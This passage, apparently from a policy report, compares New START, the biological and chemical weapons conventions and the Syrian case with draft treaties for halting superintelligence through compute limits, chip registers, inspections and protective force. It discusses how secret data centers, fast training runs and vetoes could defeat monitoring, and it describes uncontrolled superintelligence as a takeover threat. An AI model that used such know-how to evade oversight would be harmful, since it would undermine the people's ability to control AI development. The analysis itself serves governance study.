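The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It left both with enough weapons to destroy each other and limited how many they could have ready for use. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives these limits for each side:

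- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers; and
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, whether deployed or not.

Warheads in storage and short-range weapons did not count toward the limit. Each bomber counted as a single warhead however many bombs it could carry, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Fifty bombers with ten bombs each would therefore have counted as 50 warheads instead of 500. Negotiators accepted this rule because it was easy to check, even though it didn't measure destructive power very well.

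The parties exchanged data on their forces twice a year and could each inspect the other's territory up to 18 times a year. NTI's *New START Fact Sheet* (2021) adds that they notified each other when they moved weapons and watched each other with satellites and similar means. In March 2022 Russia reported 1,474 deployed warheads on 526 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The American figures were 1,515 and 686.

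Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). Bostrom's neutral monitor of AI laboratories would need some equivalent of these covers.

A made-up case shows how much a few inspections can achieve. Suppose that a state has 400 missiles and puts two extra warheads on each of 40 of them. If its rival picks ten missiles at random every year, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is about

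1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

After two years it is about 88%. The cheating state would have gained 80 warheads, roughly 5% of the limit, and its rival would still have had well over a thousand to retaliate with. Slow detection was tolerable under New START because a small violation would hardly have changed the balance of power.

The treaty had no penalties beyond complaint and withdrawal. The main deterrent was that a cheat would release its rival from the limits too.

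### Suspension and expiry

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2021, the United States and Russia extended the treaty for the five years its text allowed. On February 21, 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. It promised to stay within the numerical limits, but the United States could no longer check this on site. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data as a countermeasure. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

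No binding agreement has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal in which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. If the deal existed, that period ended in August. Russia offered to observe the warhead limit for another year and says Washington never replied, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, quoted a Kremlin spokesman in September as saying that a replacement would take long and meticulous negotiations.

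The American government wants China to join any new agreement, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. Their declaration did not mention negotiations on a treaty to reduce nuclear arms. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

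New START lasted as long as it did partly because the United States and Russia agreed on what to count and had decades of practice counting it. That was not enough to keep inspections going once relations between them collapsed.

### How AI compares

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Large numbers of specialized chips |
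| Distinctive facilities | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Large data centers, which look much alike whatever they compute |
| Civilian use | Mainly electricity and medicine, mostly with material unsuitable for bombs | Almost every industry, often on the same chips |
| Developers | Governments and closely regulated companies | Mostly private companies |
| Speed of change | Bombs need the same materials as in 1945 | Methods and chips improve every year |
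| Capable states | Nine with weapons after 80 years | The United States and China lead, and others could follow |

Supporters of a limit on AI often start from the first row. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system to prevent training runs above a set size. They chose compute because regulators can measure it before a dangerous model exists and the supply of chips passes through a few chokepoints. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The supply of uranium is much less concentrated.

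Chips are even easier to account for in one respect. The IAEA distinguishes between items that inspectors can count one by one, such as fuel assemblies, and bulk material such as powder, which they have to measure. A chip is an item, and it can carry a serial number, so an inspectorate wouldn't face the 1% measurement error of the plutonium plant. It would still have to guard against dummies, and against chips borrowed from another data center for the day of the inspection. (Methods for tracking chips have a section of their own.)

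A significant quantity of chips is much harder to define. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb however long a state takes to build it, but fewer chips can do the same training if they run for longer. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a limit that some proposals use for a training run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 chips would reach that limit in about 290 days, 10,000 in 29 days, and 100,000 in just under three days. These times are the equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time, and they vary with the size of the data center. Monthly inspections might catch a small data center during a forbidden run, but a very large one could start and finish the run between two visits.

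Dual use is harder to control in chips than in nuclear fuel. A power station can run on low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further to make a bomb, but the same chip can do ordinary civilian work or a forbidden training run without any conversion. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest building limits into the hardware, but acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready. A similar idea for nuclear fuel was to "denature" it so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb, but Baruch thought the public overestimated this safeguard.

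Radioactive particles on the walls of a former enrichment plant may show inspectors what went on there years before, but a chip keeps no lasting physical record of the models it has trained. Large data centers can be detected in other ways, mainly by their demand for electricity, but that reveals little about what the chips are computing. An AI inspectorate would therefore depend much more than a nuclear one on records made while the work was going on.

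Inspectors would also benefit from the short life of AI chips, which wear out or become obsolete within years. If states stopped making new ones, the computing power available for secret projects would gradually shrink. Ending plutonium production leaves existing stocks in place, because half of any plutonium-239 will still exist after 24,000 years.

Better methods may cancel that benefit. If they halved the compute needed for a given model every year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would after three years permit a model that had originally needed 8 × 10²⁵. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let a panel of experts revise the limit regularly. Baruch also wanted regular reviews of the line between dangerous and safe activities, but nuclear inspectors have never had to deal with changes this fast. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models grew 1.5 billion-fold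 in 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow nearly 40,000-fold in the seven years that New START gave its parties to make their reductions.

Private ownership also makes it harder to apply these models to AI. Baruch could offer to put his country's dangerous nuclear plants under international control because its government owned them. The leading AI companies belong to investors, so an international authority like the one he proposed would have to buy or seize much of their business, along with data centers that also serve ordinary customers. Safeguards like the IAEA's would not require a change of ownership, but governments would have to compel the companies to admit foreign inspectors.

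The number of capable states and the gap between them are more encouraging for an AI treaty. China rejects nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than America's, whereas Scher and colleagues put the American lead in AI at only about six months. A halt now would not leave either country far behind. But the leader would keep its trained models and experience, much as the United States would have kept its knowledge of the bomb under the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the follower might demand that the leader give something up first.

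The NPT's division between permitted and forbidden owners would be a poor model for a ban on superintelligence. Other states can tolerate American or Chinese bombs as long as those governments do not use them. A superintelligence outside human control would be dangerous whoever built it, so exempting the leading states would exempt the most likely source of the danger. New START's tolerance for small violations would not work either, because one uncontrolled superintelligence could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

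## Biological weapons: a ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans an entire class of weapon for all its members, including the great powers. It has 189 members, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever known for about 17 years after it took effect.

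### A test of purpose

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins, except of types and in quantities that they can justify for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease and protecting people from attack. The ban is therefore not absolute, as the International Committee of the Red Cross notes in its overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Outlawing the materials themselves would have stopped a good deal of medicine. A vaccine factory may need to grow a dangerous bacterium in large amounts, and doctors treat muscle spasms with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known.

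A test of purpose also covers agents that the drafters could not have listed, such as the engineered strains that biologists learned to make in later decades.

Someone could find a tank of anthrax bacteria and still not know whether it was illegal. Equipment is not much easier to judge. The convention bans weapons and equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes, but Switzerland pointed out when it joined that hardly any equipment has only that use. It reserved the right to decide for itself which items counted, and the United States objected that no state should decide this alone.

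Inspectors can't rely on quantities either. Nuclear inspectors can treat 8 kg of missing plutonium as a warning because plutonium, unlike bacteria, doesn't multiply. With enough room and nutrients, a culture that doubled every hour would grow from one milligram to about a kilogram in 20 hours, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A state could keep a tiny, legitimate sample for years and grow a stockpile when it wanted one.

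### Why there are no inspectors

Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, so the United States gave up little by signing. American officials suspected the Soviet Union would refuse any monitoring on its territory, and American intelligence agencies were not very worried about a Soviet biological attack. Nixon privately called the convention a "jackass treaty" and told an aide that the United States would respond to a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

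A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first formal complaint to the Council in 2022, accusing the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

### Biopreparat

In April 1974, two years after signing the convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and had five major institutes for military research, three pilot plants and five factories that could make either civilian products or weapons. Its scientists produced bacteria that resisted a range of antibiotics and engineered others to cause disease in new ways. Kanatjan Alibekov, who became its second-in-command, managed work on turning the Marburg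 virus, a relative of Ebola, into a weapon.

Some former Soviet biologists later gave researchers a reason for the violation. Intelligence officers had told them that the Americans were probably cheating too, because otherwise a treaty without verification would have no point. This may have been an excuse, but if they believed it, the lack of inspectors helped cause the violation, because the United States had no convincing way to show that it had stopped its own weapons program.

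### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses estimated about 105 deaths. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

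Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which can cause anthrax but rarely does. In 1980 the American government publicly blamed a biological weapons accident, but some of its allies and several independent experts thought the evidence thin, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was one of the doubters. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, American agencies had also accused the Soviet side of using "yellow rain" toxins, and his doubts probably grew because that accusation turned out to be unsubstantiated.

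Other countries could not investigate the outbreak in Sverdlovsk because the city was closed to foreigners, and the Soviet government maintained that an outbreak of disease was an internal matter, outside its duty to consult other members of the treaty.

Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, which the treaty could not do without inspections. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet biologist, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Kremlin papers at the National Security Archive document an internal struggle over the programme in 1989 and 1990. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the official story about Sverdlovsk was false. Alibekov moved to the United States the same year and confirmed Pasechnik's account there.

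In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and his colleagues traced the outbreak to the weapons plant. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant to the edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold, rather than along a line downwind of the plant.

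The violation began on the day the convention took effect and lasted at least until 1992, when Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme. For 13 of those 17 years, after Sverdlovsk, other governments had a strong clue that it was happening. The American government says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Trying to add verification later

In 1991 the members set up a committee of experts called VEREX to assess possible verification measures. The experts had to judge, among other things, how well each measure could distinguish forbidden from permitted work and how it would affect research. The BWC Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all members, began drafting a binding protocol in 1995.

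By 2001 its chairman had put together a compromise. States would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some of their vaccine plants. Inspectors would visit a limited number of declared sites, chosen at random, and members could request an investigation if they suspected a violation.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would do little to catch or deter cheats and would put American biodefence secrets and American companies' confidential information at risk. He did not think that rewording it would help.

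His first reason has some force, because a country that cheats can leave a secret laboratory out of its declaration. In a project called Bacchus, an American government team had recently built a small working germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to find out whether terrorists could do it unnoticed. The plant made only harmless bacteria. But the Soviet programme had hidden much of its work inside large civilian plants, and giving inspectors a right to visit them might have made that considerably harder.

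The worry about commercial secrets was also reasonable. A drug company's most valuable property may be a particular strain of microbe, and an inspector who swabbed a tank could carry it away. Limits on sampling that protected the company would also protect a weapons programme disguised as one. Secrecy around biodefence creates the same problem. When journalists revealed Bacchus in September 2001, outsiders had only the American government's word that its purpose was defensive.

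Members put verification back on the agenda after twenty-one years, when a review conference in 2022 created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group can act only by consensus. It failed to finish in December 2025 and continued into 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports by observer Richard Guthrie, describes questions from the United States about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions.

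By the end of the August session, 93.5% of the draft text had formal or informal agreement, as Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure makes success look closer than it is, because no paragraph commits anyone until all the members accept the whole document. The document would set up a further working group to develop verification measures, along with bodies to advise on science and encourage cooperation, but it would not provide inspectors. The last session is scheduled for December 7–11, 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode without an agreement.

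In September 2025, Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly an American-led effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a meaningful opportunity. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical blog post, found very little substance in what followed. At a meeting in Geneva that December, American officials suggested that AI could help governments fill in their reports to other members and flag worrying research, but they hardly mentioned verification. Software can search more data than inspectors could read, but somebody still has to obtain the data from a state that wants to hide it.

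The members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have been without verification for more than half a century. Governments negotiating an AI treaty might be tempted to get signatures first and settle verification afterwards, but that could lead to a similar delay.

### What inspectors added for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the obvious comparison, because chemicals also have civilian uses and what the treaty bans also depends on intended use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance.

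| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| What it bans | Germs and toxins without a peaceful justification | Toxic chemicals without a permitted purpose |
| Declarations | Annual reports that the treaty text does not require | Compulsory, for weapons and for much of the chemical industry |
| Routine inspections | None | At declared military and industrial sites |
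| Inspections on suspicion | Only through the Security Council | Any member can demand one at any site |
| Permanent staff | A handful | About 500 |

The CWC supplements the test of purpose with three lists of chemicals. The strictest covers substances such as sarin that have almost no use except as weapons, and the loosest covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. The lists determine which plants a state must declare and which inspectors visit. A chemical missing from the lists is still illegal if somebody intends it as a weapon. An AI treaty could likewise combine a broad prohibition with a narrower, measurable threshold, such as the size of a training run, for deciding where to inspect.

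Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are meant to find undeclared sites. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. The host may also cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The notice and delay can add up to five days, which would be enough to remove much of the evidence, although chemical traces are hard to remove completely. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands one may anger the host, invite a demand in return, and look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

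Routine inspection has achieved much more. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared by then, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. Russia's declared stock had been destroyed by 2017. Yet the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* repeats Britain's accusation that Russia used Novichok, a nerve agent, in Britain in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies this. If Britain is right, Russia's declaration was incomplete, even though inspectors verified that everything on it was destroyed.

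### Syria

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. Sio (2026) writes in *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog* that an international mission had overseen the destruction of the declared stockpile by August 2014. Inspectors also verified that Syria had destroyed all 27 production facilities it declared. This was a considerable success in the middle of a civil war.

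But the declaration was false. Syria had listed 26 sites, and more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Inspectors found gaps from 2014 onwards and said repeatedly that they could not accept the declaration as complete, but they couldn't find out what was missing while the government was misleading them.

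Other governments could not make Syria tell the truth either. The regime used sarin and chlorine again in 2017 and 2018, and the United States twice responded with airstrikes. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to correct its declaration. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

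The new Syrian government let inspectors into undeclared sites only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets there. A UN official told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Syria regained its voting rights in July and has since destroyed 42 aerial bombs, its first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Some of the arsenal may never be found. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration is possible.

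Inspectors gave the world a credible warning within about a year, whereas the warning in the Soviet case took a decade or more. It took another 12 years and a change of regime to find the hidden weapons.

### Is AI more like biology?

A treaty that banned AI systems meant to harm humanity would have a worse version of the BWC's problem. A Soviet weapons scientist knew that he was making a weapon, but the developer of a catastrophic superintelligence might sincerely intend it to cure diseases, and would then pass any test of purpose. Bostrom's common good principle has the same weakness. An AI treaty would therefore have to limit an activity or a capability, whatever the developer's intentions.

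AI also resembles biology more than it resembles nuclear weapons in several other ways. Much of the knowledge is in published papers, the equipment reveals little about its owner's intentions, and stolen model weights are as easy to multiply as the milligram of bacteria. Mahley's objection about commercial secrets would also come up again, since an inspector who could read a company's training code could leave with some of its most valuable property. The CWC's rule about covering unrelated equipment is a partial answer, but it works less well when the code inspectors need to examine is also what the company wants to keep secret.

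The most important difference is size. The Bacchus team needed only a small building, whereas training a leading AI model has so far required a very large data center, which a state can't easily disguise as an ordinary laboratory. This makes inspection more promising for AI than for biological weapons, at least while frontier training stays this big, though the argument doesn't apply to research that needs few chips.

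Size alone would not be enough, however. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and its own factories, and outsiders still failed to recognize what it was for. AI inspectors might locate every large data center and still be unable to tell, once inside, what it was being used for. They would also have much less room for error than the members of the BWC, who survived 17 years of cheating because the Soviet Union never used its biological arsenal in a war.

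### Did the rivals cooperate?

Supporters of AI treaties sometimes cite the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can cooperate despite deep distrust. It is good evidence that rivals can sign a treaty, but it is close to a counterexample on compliance, since the Soviet Union cheated from the start. The United States gave up weapons that President Nixon thought it could do without, and few leaders in Washington or Beijing think of advanced AI that way.

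Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and he gives the Biological Weapons Convention a major part of the credit. The Soviet Union worked hard to hide its programme, which suggests that it expected open defiance to have some consequences. But armies had other reasons to avoid germs, which act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint was due to the treaty. AI is useful to armies and companies long before it becomes dangerous to everyone, so a norm of restraint would have to overcome much stronger temptations.

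The CWC is the more encouraging precedent. The United States and Russia let foreign inspectors into their weapons depots and destroyed the stocks they had declared. But negotiators worked on the treaty for more than a decade and finished it only after the Cold War ended.

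## Draft treaties to stop superintelligence

Governments alarmed about superintelligence might not have a decade to negotiate, so several researchers have drafted treaties in advance. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley released the most developed draft in November 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using today's AI. The draft has 15 articles, each with a commentary, and Scher and colleagues call many of the numbers their best guesses.

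### Two governments in charge

Under Article I, members promise not to build superintelligence and not to allow work that brings it materially closer, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A developer can't escape the rule by having good intentions, which avoids the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention.

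Article III creates an Executive Council with two members at first, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues chose them because most frontier development happens there, and because a small council can change the rules quickly. Both must agree to any decision. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. In an emergency its director can change the training limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

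Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but its legal status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The treaty shares most of its text with the draft described above, but its council has 15 members instead of two: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by a conference of all the parties. Most decisions take a simple majority.

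The difference matters most when somebody suspects a secret project. Both drafts allow challenge inspections, with access to the site within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country. In the book's version, a majority of the council can order one. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both agree, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, a veto that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention don't have.

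Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with intelligence gathering. The Technical Body gives the two governments everything it learns, and they combine it with what their own agencies find. Members must also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Defectors revealed the Soviet germ programme, so the asylum clause could be one of the more useful ones.

### The limits and the reasons for them

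The draft measures groups of chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Limit | What it does | Why this number |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans any larger training run | It is slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025, which leaves a margin for better methods |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bans any larger run that further trains a model from before the agreement | Many powerful models are already public. Governments can't stop people using them but can stop large modifications |
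| 10²² FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring for any larger run that is still allowed | Models of this size have seemed harmless so far, and hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Requires any larger group of chips to be in a declared, monitored facility | A forbidden run on so few chips would take about two years, and hardly any private individuals own more |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. The training limits and the chip limit are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model easily but a forbidden one only very slowly. A lower chip limit would be safer, but small clusters are hard to find.

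By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using them. Other arms control treaties have also set limits below existing levels. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

### An invented training run

Suppose Brazil has joined the agreement, and a Brazilian company wants to train a model that translates between Portuguese and indigenous languages. The training run will take 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can finish in about six days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

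Before the run starts, Brazil has to send the Technical Body a report with the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The Technical Body's staff also get supervised access to the data. At the data center, inspectors from the United States and China check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both have to approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The draft sets no deadline for them. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, 30 days of silence would count as approval, although the agency could keep asking for more time.

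On the third day of training, the Technical Body asks for a copy of the half-trained model and finds that it has become unexpectedly good at designing other AI systems. The Technical Body orders a pause, and if the company obeys, the run stays suspended until the Technical Body considers it safe.

If the company ignores the order, its run will pass 10²⁴ FLOP on the twelfth day. Brazil must then report the violation and stop the run. If Brazil protects the company instead, any other member can complain. Brazil has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. After that the Council can impose extra monitoring, make Brazil give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force.

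Five days is too long for the complaints procedure to stop a breakout at a large data center. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, and in five days they could perform more than 40 times that many operations. The draft relies instead on continuous monitoring at every declared site, and it requires owners to switch off any chips whose use the Technical Body can't verify. A secret site would have no monitors. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centers within days or weeks, but they are much less confident about small ones.

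### Chips and research

Members have 120 days to find all their larger chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register, which they update every 90 days. They must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Large data centers can stay where they are. Private owners keep their property, but those with smaller clusters may have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

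Gathering chips in known places makes them easier to inspect and also easier to destroy, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage. A government might disagree after seeing Iran's declared nuclear sites bombed.

Inspectors monitor new chips from the factory onwards, and a factory they can't monitor has to stop making them. The Council may also cap annual production so that no member can build up a large stock and then leave the treaty. A stricter treaty would destroy the chips and the factories. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving other governments plenty of time to react. Scher and colleagues accept a shorter breakout time because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

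Limits on computing would soon stop working if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, 16 chips could do in three years what takes 432 today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

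The draft therefore restricts research into:

- much better methods of training general-purpose AI;
- ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites; and
- better AI chips and better ways of making them.

The Technical Body decides which of this work to ban and which only to monitor. Members may not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues include the ban on better chips, even though more efficient chips would also save electricity on permitted work, because a data center that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

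These rules have some precedent in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out independently. But AI research is far more widespread than nuclear physics was in 1946, and checking that it has stopped would be much harder than counting chips. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft goes further than Scher and colleagues' draft. It restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and it lets the agency monitor the whereabouts of people who used to work on restricted topics.

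### States outside the agreement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty never bound India, Israel or Pakistan, and all three built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on superintelligence cannot allow such exceptions, because even one superintelligence, built anywhere, would be too dangerous. Under their draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Even advanced chips for other purposes, such as those in smartphones, would need authorization.

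A member, by contrast, could usually buy AI chips easily from other members. This gives states a practical reason to join, especially those that can't make their own chips. Outsiders could still rent computing from monitored data centers in member states, unless the members decided to end that too.

### Force and withdrawal

Article XII allows what the draft calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, a member may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military force. Members may take these actions even against a state that never joined. Except in an emergency, sanctions and diplomacy come first.

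The attacking state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows the rules. Most treaties do not state such threats, but Scher and colleagues think an explicit threat deters better and is easier to limit.

The attacker doesn't need the Council's permission. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Every other penalty in the draft has the same problem. If one of the two broke the agreement, the other could act on its own intelligence with its own weapons, much as it could without a treaty. The treaty would give it better information and a stronger legal argument, but no more physical power to make its rival stop.

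A member can leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it must surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains a possible target for protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for such strict terms.

These terms would work well for a state that left for an unrelated reason, but a state that left to build superintelligence probably wouldn't hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These would act faster than sanctions, but each government would have to trust that its rival couldn't use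 them without good cause.

### What could defeat the agreement

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. In an appendix, they outline a gradual approach that starts with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and data centers, test methods of inspection, and only later accept binding limits. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft advises against such small steps because its authors think the situation is already out of control.

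The gradual route is more realistic politically, but it may take too long. Scher and colleagues claim only that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Its limits apply mainly to training, so they would not cover any gains from giving finished models more computing time. If a finished model were dangerous to run, or could do much of the research needed to build its successor, inspectors would also have to control what people used it for, which is harder to check and more intrusive.

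In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously have such abilities. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a government adopting the draft now would have to reassess that judgement and might have to restrict the use of some existing models.

### Two earlier proposals

Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed the same 10²⁴ limit two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The text is much shorter and leaves most of the checking for later. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate in good faith to create an enforcement agency. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly put off verification.

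| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | A council of 15, mostly by majority | Members, until they agree on an agency |
| Smaller runs | Inspectors approve those above 10²² FLOP | The agency approves those above 10²² FLOP, if necessary by silence | National rules apply above 10²¹ FLOP |
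| Existing models above 10²⁴ FLOP | People may keep using them | People may keep using them | Members ban their possession and use |
| Suspected secret sites | Inspection if both governments agree | Inspection if a majority agrees | Members negotiate a procedure later |
| Use of force | Any member, as a last resort | Any member, as a last resort | No provision, but members report suspects to the UN Security Council |

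Miotti's treaty is stricter in one respect, because it would forbid people to possess or use the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues would leave alone. This ban would be almost impossible to enforce, since the developers of some of these models have published the weights. The treaty would enter into force after any two states had ratified it, so it would be easy to start but could begin without either of the leading AI powers. Members could leave after six months. The treaty also adds a useful requirement that members practise stopping a dangerous training run, much as cities practise for earthquakes.

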